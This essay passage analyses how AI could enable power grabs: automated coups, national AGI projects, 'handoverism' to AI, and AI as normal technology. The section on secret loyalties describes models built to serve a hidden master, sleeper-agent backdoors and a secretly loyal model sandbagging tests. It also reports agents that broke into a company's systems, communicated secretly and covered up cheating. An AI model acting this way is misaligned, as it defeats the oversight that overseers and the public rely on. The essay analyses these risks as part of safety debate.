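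The robots wouldn't have to make up most of the army. Suppose ten battalions are near a capital and everyone expects a coup to succeed if six join. A general who commands one battalion has to win over five other commanders, all of whom are waiting to see what the rest do. If four of the others are automated and obey him, he needs only one more, and every commander can work that out. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. It also says that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which fits Singh's theory. A few automated battalions could upset that expectation even if the human soldiers stayed loyal.

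### Secret loyalties

Even if a government writes excellent rules for its AI, the systems it buys might not follow them because they have secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to work for the institution that uses it. Foreign governments, officials or senior employees could all try to create one, but Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely to do so.

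The argument depends on AI taking over the work of building AI. Today people do much of the technical work of training a model, and they would probably notice if a colleague gave a prominent model a hidden purpose. A chief executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems would have few colleagues left to notice. If those systems made the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of the models ended up in ministries and the army. Checks when the army buys its systems might then come too late.

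Forethought cites demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a certain condition is met. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But a rule about a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, and Forethought accepts that the deception it has seen so far is basic and easy to discover.

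On this view, detection methods will improve, but the outsiders who check a company's models may have weaker AI than the company, or may not get to see the training data and the inside of the model. The danger is therefore greatest when one company is far ahead of everyone else, because nobody else would then be competent to check its work.

A hidden loyalty shared by thousands of AI systems is usually presented as an advantage for the plotter, but I think it is also a weakness. If ten thousand military robots run copies of the same model, convincing evidence of it in one exposes them all, whereas catching one human spy rarely exposes the others. The plotter would also have to trust the robots without a rehearsal, while a general planning a coup can at least sound out his friends.

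A plotter might also be wrong to trust his AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay about AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents had a will of their own, but says they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. Nobody would want to rely on agents like that in a coup. Forethought answers that the danger remains if the unreliability is hidden. A plotter might succeed with the help of systems that had aims of their own, and the systems might then take power from him.

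### Exclusive access to the best AI

The last part of Forethought's argument is that a small group might have much better AI than everyone else and use it to work out how to seize power, even if the army used no AI.

Forethought expects the number of companies at the frontier to shrink. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI could do AI research might also pull away from its competitors, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Inside a company, only a few people would probably have access to the most dangerous abilities, and executives could demand access for themselves, arguing that it made them more productive. When Forethought wrote its report, nothing required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

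A mild version of this has already happened. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* recounts that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its model Mythos in the spring of 2026 because it was too good at hacking, and planned to use it first to find security flaws in critical systems. If the danger was real, this was responsible, but it also meant that a few organisations temporarily had a hacking tool that others lacked. Safety and equal access can conflict even when everyone involved means well.

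Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. That is a big assumption. Even a few thousand copies would help a plotter, though, by giving expert advice with less risk of exposure. Any lawyer, strategist or weapons engineer who joins a conspiracy might report it to the police, while AI advisers loyal to the plotter wouldn't.

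One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all of these elements. In 2030 the American government puts all advanced AI development under one director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. His motive is fairly decent at first. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he takes the advice of an AI that only he can use and makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. The army buys those systems, and when the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director has robots surround the White House.

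### Three routes to power

In a military coup, the plotter takes control of automated forces that the state already has. The plotter could be a president the systems were openly designed to obey, a developer they were secretly designed to obey, or someone who had hacked them. This resembles the coups that Singh studied, except that fewer people could refuse to take part. The Soviet ministers who attempted a coup in 1991 failed partly because commanders hesitated, which automated units that accepted the order would not have done.

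A group outside the state might also build its own force. Forethought worries that AI and robots could design and produce weapons without any human workers who might alert the authorities. Private armies sometimes threaten governments. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, took over a Russian military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Most of the regular army neither joined him nor did much to stop him, as Singh's theory would predict for officers who don't know who will win. Prigozhin turned back within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

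But Wagner was never a secret. The Russian state had funded and armed it. A hidden force would have to buy land, metal, electricity and chips from somebody, even if no human worked in its factory. So I find the private army the least convincing of the three routes, at least in a country whose government is paying attention.

The remaining route is for an elected leader to dismantle the checks on his power one at a time, often by legal or nearly legal means. In 2011 Hungary's governing party lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than two hundred of them. A leader who does this still has to fill the empty posts, and people who are both loyal and competent are hard to find. AI officials could make the posts much easier to fill. Forethought adds that AI could help such a leader with propaganda and strategy, and find weak points in the constitution. 80,000 Hours'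 *AI-enabled power grabs* stresses surveillance and law enforcement, which a leader could use to subdue the opposition whether or not he had been elected.

Nobody may notice when a small group succeeds in seizing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America that still holds elections, which are won by the candidate who offers the best material benefits. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes, but people don't mind because they are getting richer. This is close to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that some people are clearly in charge.

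### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus that Forethought's newsletter also carried, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

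Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in most of that 23%. In the likeliest scenario, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, and in the next likeliest, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. This share is small mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could use its powers to block it.

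The ranking makes sense. To control the future, a small group has to take over a powerful state, and that state has to come to dominate the others. An autocrat has already done the first part. An alliance between a head of government and a company is dangerous because the president lawfully commands the army and the chief executive can build advanced AI, and neither can do both alone. In Mann's terms, they would combine political and military power with economic power.

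I wouldn't put much weight on the 23% itself. The author says the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can keep a person's beliefs consistent, but it can't add evidence. There is no record of past cases to check it against, and few people work on the question, so it is hard to find an outside expert who might catch a mistake.

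The 23% figure is the chance of this happening if both assumptions hold, not the overall chance. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would put the overall chance at about 7% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23), leaving out worlds in which alignment fails and somebody attempts a coup anyway. The estimate also depends on the cut-off for group size. A world run by the 24-member Politburo that China's Communist Party chose in 2022 would count, but one run by a committee of thirty wouldn't.

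*Breakthrough Journal* criticises precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe in general, and asks forecasters to examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. The post partly does this by going through the routes one by one and ending with the questions that would most change its author's mind. The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the total probability, but it also rests on one person's judgement, and others disagree. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Basu argues that the realistic danger is a handful of extremely rich individuals using AI to set up a global dictatorship, which seems closer to the route through company leaders than the one through presidents.

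### Who could stop it?

Governments have stopped powerful businessmen before. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators halted the stock-market launch of his payments company, Ant Group. It would have been the largest launch in history. Ma stayed out of public view for about three months. An AI company also needs buildings, electricity and staff, all of which a government can interfere with.

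nonplus largely accepts this objection, which is why the figure for company leaders is low. Forethought's reply is that a government has to know what it is dealing with. A company could keep its best models to itself, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests. The company might also win the government over instead of fighting it. And if the danger comes from the head of government, the power to stop companies doesn't help, and may be what he uses to bring them under his control.

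Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government to lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence. One reason is that company boards weren't designed to restrain political power, so a company's system might answer only to its chief executive. However, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against putting AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. I think both worries are justified. A private project may be easier for one person to control from the inside, but it has a government above it, unlike a national project.

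Another objection is that other people would have AI too. The technologist Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that competition between several companies reduces the risk of a monopoly, that open models reduce it further, and that people could use different AIs to check one another. According to TechRadar's *We can't get it back*, Sam Altman told a podcast that one person, company or country becoming far too powerful was one of two ways AI could go badly wrong. He said he preferred to have several competing AI efforts, which would include his own company, OpenAI.

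Forethought agrees that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same AI capabilities. It doubts that they will, because companies won't sell the most dangerous ones, and even a few months' lead could become an enormous advantage once AI speeds up its own development. Equal access to AI also has limits, because an opposition party with advisers as clever as the president's still loses if he controls the military robots. Rival AI is a much better check on a company leader, who has to outwit everyone, than on a president who already has an army.

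Armies are also slow to change. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. If armies automate at that pace, legislatures, courts and the army itself will have years to decide whom the machines should obey. Forethought replies that war, or the threat of it, can speed up the process. Ukraine had only a small drone industry in early 2022 and made more than a million drones in 2024. But people fly nearly all of those drones, so Ukraine's army needs more trained people than before. The risk of a coup depends on how quickly an army learns to do without its soldiers, and armies have barely begun to do that.

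Slow deployment protects against a military coup and delays the arrival of secretly loyal AI in the army, but it does little to stop a leader who uses better AI than his opponents have to weaken the courts and the press. It also gives Forethought's critics no reason to delay settling the chain of command, which would be much easier to do before the robots arrive.

### Fear of a coup as a reason to seize power

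Warnings about coups can be useful to people who want power. In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan, and more than two hundred people died. The threat was real, but it also gave Erdoğan an opportunity to increase his power. His government declared a state of emergency and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. AI may make this problem worse. A president could accuse a company of building secret loyalties into its models and take the company over, and the public would have no easy way to tell whether he was right.

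Honest people could also make the mistake of concentrating power out of fear. A president who sincerely feared an AI company would have a reason to seize it, and a chief executive who expected this would have a reason to protect himself first. The director in Forethought's scenario makes his systems loyal to himself because he is afraid of what the Pentagon will do with them. Naam says more broadly that the proposed solutions to AI's dangers are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism.

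Forethought favors safeguards that don't give anyone more control. It recommends that several independent groups have access to the best AI, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also argues that even powerful leaders should want such rules, because none can be sure of being the one who ends up in power. Leaders may not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity early could matter more than catching plotters later.

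This seems right about the supplier rule and the limit on command, which would restrain both a president and a company leader. It is less convincing about government oversight of AI companies, which Forethought also recommends. Oversight is the main protection against a company leader acting alone, but it also brings officials and executives closer together, and an alliance between them is one of the most likely routes in the November estimates. Oversight by a legislature would carry less of this risk than oversight by the president's own staff. Forethought does ask for technical expertise in both branches of government, but a legislature controlled by the president's party might still not use it.

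## The view that some concentration of power is needed for safety

Some people who worry about AI think that spreading it widely would be at least as dangerous as letting a few people control it. A dictator with the only advanced AI could do terrible harm, but so could any of a million people who could use AI to make a plague at home. Few of them like concentrated power for its own sake, and they disagree about who should have it. Proposals include a global authority, one national project, an alliance of democracies and, most controversially, AI systems themselves.

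### A world that anyone could destroy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general form of the argument in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to the paper, explains that a white ball is a technology that makes people much better off, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without getting a black one, but nobody knows how to undo an invention.

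A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only states have so far made enough of either. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, which governments could hardly ban.

Suppose that one person in a million would set off such a bomb, and that each bomb would kill 150,000 people. In a world of eight billion, 8,000 bombers would kill 1.2 billion people, or 15% of the population, which is enough for Bostrom to count civilisation as devastated. Arresting a bomber afterwards saves none of the victims, and prison doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even a police force that caught 99% of bombers beforehand would miss 80 of them, who would kill 12 million people.

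Bostrom hypothesizes that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary enough that a few will do the worst thing available. He sees little hope of changing everyone's motives, so his main remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings for signs of bomb-making, and human officers review whatever it flags. A global authority would have to stop any country from opting out, since bombers could work undisturbed there.

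Whoever ran this surveillance system would have more power over other people than any government has ever had. Courts could limit who saw the recordings, but the officers could watch the judges too. Bostrom knows that a tyrant might take over the system, and *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* notes that he treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. His threshold for devastation counts only deaths and lost income, though, so a permanent world dictatorship that kept its subjects alive and prosperous wouldn't meet it. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be about as bad as the deaths of 15% of humanity has to weigh the risk of dictatorship against the risk of devastation, and the hypothesis covers only the risk of devastation.

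Another sceptic, the economist Robin Hanson, doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The history of nuclear weapons supports him so far, since only nine states have them after eighty years. But Bostrom is worried about technologies that nobody has invented yet, and a good record with existing ones is weak evidence about those.

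### One project instead of several

AI could make Bostrom's thought experiment a practical problem if a widely available model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Only a few organisations can build the most capable models, so a government could control those organisations, perhaps by merging them, which would be less intrusive than watching everybody.

The best-known proposals for a merger were mainly about beating China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else.

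The safety argument is that a single national AI project would be less dangerous than several competing companies. It wouldn't have to rush a release to beat a domestic competitor, and it would have only one set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to protect from theft. The country would also risk building an uncontrollable AI once instead of once for every company.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds these advantages less certain than they look. Regulators could slow rival companies without merging them, and rivals sometimes make each other safer by looking for faults in each other's systems. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified the merger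 as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. A single project could afford better security, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and it might grow to have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

The merger would put the most powerful technology in the country under one director and, in practice, the president. People outside the project would probably have worse AI, because no competitors would push the project to sell its best systems. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. It accepts that these limits would be weaker than competition. Companies lose customers to rivals when they stop offering good products, but the project would suffer for breaking a rule only if somebody were strong enough to enforce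 it.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates, and says a higher figure could change its conclusion.

Invented numbers can illustrate this dependence. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident or theft. Suppose a lone project also has a 10% chance of helping somebody seize power, and each competitor able to expose the plot halves that chance. The totals add the two risks.

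| Number of projects | Accident or theft in at least one | Seizure of power | Total | Total if a lone project's seizure risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Having three projects is safest if a lone project has a 10% chance of enabling a seizure of power, and having one is safest if that chance is 2%. Each extra project adds almost two percentage points of accident risk but reduces the risk of a seizure by less than the one before. So even someone who fears a seizure of power far more than accidents has little reason to want dozens of projects. The danger of having several is probably smaller than the table shows, because projects that use the same methods would tend to fail in the same way, and a competitor with equally good AI might contain the damage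 from a failure.

Some supporters of a merger say that it will happen anyway, so governments should design it well and early. Forethought disagrees, arguing that if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. It adds that regulators could stop a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell models to its rivals that were trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

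### A lead shared by democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead in AI together. They should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" over their adversaries, he argued, and offer its benefits to other countries that joined them. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would remain as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

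A coalition of democracies would concentrate military power in several governments instead of one, each answerable to its own voters. In theory, no single leader could command the whole coalition, but the United States has far more of the companies and computing power than its allies, so a shared lead could easily become an American one. Most people live outside democracies and would also have no vote in the matter.

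Amodei has since put more emphasis on restraining whoever holds the lead. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the danger of AI companies usurping power. In September 2026 he called for the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, and a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology to the government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him as answering that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company. He preferred oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, but he did not promise to hand over his company and said the arrangement would take years, which leaves company leaders holding the power until then. He hasn't withdrawn the 2024 essay, and still cites it as an example of his support for democratic control.

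Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which its author calls a work in progress, drafts a plain-English treaty for governments to build advanced AI together. Joint development would go further than the oversight Amodei describes, because no company or single government would own the most capable system.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against the race for superintelligence from its supporters' own premises. They assume that the first state to build it could defeat every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Such an advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in ability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden leap would also leave engineers the least time to learn how to control the system. Rivals who saw the leap coming would have a reason to attack first.

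Their argument about democracy follows from the same premise. If a system can defeat the Chinese army, whoever controls it, whether a company, the project's director or part of the security establishment, can also defeat Congress, the courts and the rest of the American army. Democracy would survive only if those few people were decent and competent. Like Forethought, Katzke and Futerman think the system should refuse some of its operators' orders. Deciding which ones takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

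The real Manhattan Project supports their point about secrecy. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months in 1945 without being told about the atomic bomb, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. But the United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and nobody used the bomb to take over the country. In 1946 Congress gave control of it to a civilian commission. This is only modestly reassuring, because the project needed more than 100,000 workers and a nuclear weapon is nearly useless for governing one's fellow citizens, while superintelligence might have neither limitation.

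Someone who expects AI to give a smaller military advantage could support a national project without believing that the project would overpower Congress. But a smaller advantage would also weaken the case for the project, because there would be less reason to merge the companies or to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that both are complying, since each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, often from the same data centres.

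### Handing authority to AI

Each of these plans leaves some people with enormous power. In late 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about "handoverism", the idea that broad authority should pass to AI systems that people have come to trust.

Supporters of this view argue from how bad the alternatives could be. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who didn't want a handover to AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and who thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who is more enthusiastic and says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction.

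Parekh (2026) lists milder versions in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, under names such as "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". The second name comes from political philosophy, where it means a state that only protects people from force and fraud. An AI with only that job could do the policing in Bostrom's scenario without any official seeing the recordings.

This works only if the AI is trustworthy. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would have consented. Staff at the company that built the AI would probably be the ones who judged it to be aligned. If their chief executive had secretly made it loyal to himself, giving the AI authority would put him in control.

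Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". In a lecture in October, he said that people in the industry accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, he describes a handover that happens much as Kulveit and colleagues expect, with competition pushing human managers aside.

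On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that unnamed sources described support for surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI as common inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had both said publicly that people should keep control. The Axios story also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Obsolete repeats this detail.

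Amodei called the claim absurd the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply, in which he wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by saying that it makes better and faster decisions. He thought self-government would be worth more even if they were right, and he applied the same reasoning to rule by AI. He distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more autonomy for AI is often worthwhile. He also accused his rivals of talking about human agency while selling more and more automation.

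In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the estimate is a rough impression at best. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks no AI company has a good plan, found that the denial matched everything else Amodei had said in public. Mowshowitz also notes that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected the silent consensus. Commercial motives make the dispute harder to judge, since Ball and Altman work for Anthropic's main competitor, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public at about the same time.

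Almost everyone involved says people should stay in control, but they are much less clear about how. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes people can use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks the industry will fail at this on its current path and doesn't know a good way to limit the pace of progress. Amodei wants governments, companies and individuals to share the decisions about AI's autonomy. *Obsolete* raises the objection that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody has voted on that.

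Ball's alternative could bring back the problem of the single project, because people would remain in charge but there would be very few of them. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his lecture, says that he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry.

Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Somebody would then have to make sure that nobody else built it. Every government would have to let inspectors into all the large data centres in its territory. That is far less intrusive than Bostrom's necklaces, but it would still require a global authority strong enough to overrule the richest companies and the most powerful states.

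## The view that AI spreads power or changes its balance little

Plans to limit dangerous AI to a few actors depend on somebody being able to hold a lead over everyone else. Many people doubt that anyone can, or think the lead would matter less than its holder hoped. Some expect hospitals, ministries and firms to adopt AI slowly enough to keep control of it. Others expect AI to give ordinary citizens expertise that only officials and companies could afford before. Both groups can point out that the best model rarely stays the best for more than a few months.

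### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the slow version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool like electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

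People who hold this view point to the gap between what a model can do and its effects outside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan divides that gap into four stages. A developer improves a model, somebody turns it into a product, people try the product and learn its faults, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. He thinks the last stage takes decades. Factory owners who first bought electric generators put them where the steam engine had stood, and this didn't work well. It took about forty years to develop factories with machines laid out along an assembly line, which also required new training, hiring methods and labour laws.

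At each stage, someone can say no. For example, a hospital can refuse to let a model prescribe drugs, and a regulator can forbid it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the benefits and risks of AI arrive when people deploy it, so governments should worry less about how fast models improve. They don't expect progress to stall, but they still expect its effects to be gradual.

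Their early evidence of low use is striking, but it dates from before AI agents were in wide use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In the American Medical Association's survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

More recently, Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent does the same task equally well twice and whether it can tell that it has failed. The usual tests would give the same 70% score to an agent that handles seven kinds of benefits claim perfectly and three kinds badly, and to one that fails on any claim three times in ten without warning. A benefits office could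 automate seven kinds of claim with the first agent but none with the second.

Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), told him that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal, even if it takes decades. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen over a forty-year transition, because it only requires firms and ministries to keep finding AI cheaper than people. Narayanan thinks people will be able to refuse to let this happen. He says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems were aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore mainly about politics. The *Guide* more or less says this when it calls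 the framework "as much a prescription as a prediction".

Slow diffusion also protects much better against some dangers than others. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm even if no organisation has adopted AI first. The same is true of a chief executive who plots a takeover using his own company's best model.

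### Defence without restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would deal with attackers by making society more resilient. For example, they want governments to screen orders for synthetic biology and to help hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software. They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal.

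Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restrictions partly because they fear that licences for AI models would give governments lasting authority over what companies and researchers may publish, and that each new technology would enlarge it. American officials have tried to impose such limits before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking.

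Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions would achieve little, because they see no bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear controls rely on. But in *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Akash Kapur (a different person from Sayash Kapoor) say that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips. Governments could use that to slow the training of the largest models, though not to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience, the approach they favor, needs many agencies to cooperate and that the American federal government isn't good at that.

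### Cheap expertise for citizens

The economist Lionel Page is more hopeful about who gains. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario and a bad one. In the good one, AI makes knowledge so easy to get that patients can question their doctors, customers can spot a bad deal, and voters can check a politician's claim against the evidence and her past statements. Politicians who expect this would have more reason to avoid dubious claims.

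He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI models to research political questions became better at telling true information from false, by about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search. The result is reassuring, since chatbots might have misled people, but it is weak evidence that AI will strengthen citizens more than search engines already have.

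His other example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to check the expenses of members of parliament. It flagged suspicious claims and published them for anyone to look into. Doing this by hand would have taken volunteers a huge amount of time. But Rosie could check the expenses only because parliament disclosed them.

Cheap expertise probably helps the weaker side most when a question has an answer that both sides can reach. Suppose a landlord keeps $900 of a tenant's deposit. It isn't worth it for her to pay a lawyer $300 an hour to read the lease, but an AI model can read it for almost nothing. The landlord already had a lawyer, so AI helps her more than it helps him. If the case goes to court and each side's chances depend on how much argument it can produce, the advantage may go to whoever can pay for more AI. The *Guide* similarly argues that productivity gains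 in legal services tend to feed an arms race.

Page says his good scenario requires that AI agents serve the people who use them, and that competition and transparency limit developers' influence over what the agents say. A voter who checks every claim with one company's assistant depends on that company instead of on politicians.

In the bad scenario, the government gets the cheap expertise. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants watching a population of 16 million, or about one watcher for every 60 people. At that ratio, the United States would need almost six million watchers. AI agents could do the work for a fraction of the cost. Page doesn't say which scenario is likelier, and both could happen in the same country, leaving citizens better informed about their rulers but less able to act against them.

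### How competitive is the AI industry?

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, argued in the *New York Times* that AI companies had become fiercely competitive, contrary to fears of monopoly. He pointed to steeply falling costs, open models and the ease of switching between suppliers, according to *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, the Bretton Woods Committee's short summary of the article.

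Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had thought something similar in December 2025, but by the spring of 2026 he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the business and that Meta and xAI had dropped back. He expected cybersecurity to widen their lead. If criminals attack a bank with the best model, the bank has to defend itself with one at least as good, so neither side can settle for a cheaper model. Smith thinks lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention could work the same way. In the extreme case, a few people would end up with most of the economy's purchasing power.

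In July, Narayanan and Kapur counted three companies at the frontier, including Google, rather than Smith's two. In August, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it matched recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead also keeps changing. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 53 points in early September, and by the end of the month Anthropic had the top two models, with 58 and 56. So Smith was probably too quick to drop Google, but the leading group is still very small.

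AI companies' revenue is growing extremely fast, though outsiders don't know exactly how fast. News reports usually give a run rate, which is one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* (2026), a blog post, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a rise in Anthropic's run rate from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $44 billion. It dates the second figure to mid-2026 but the SemiAnalysis report to late April, so at least one of those dates is imprecise. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is about a fifth of Walmart's.

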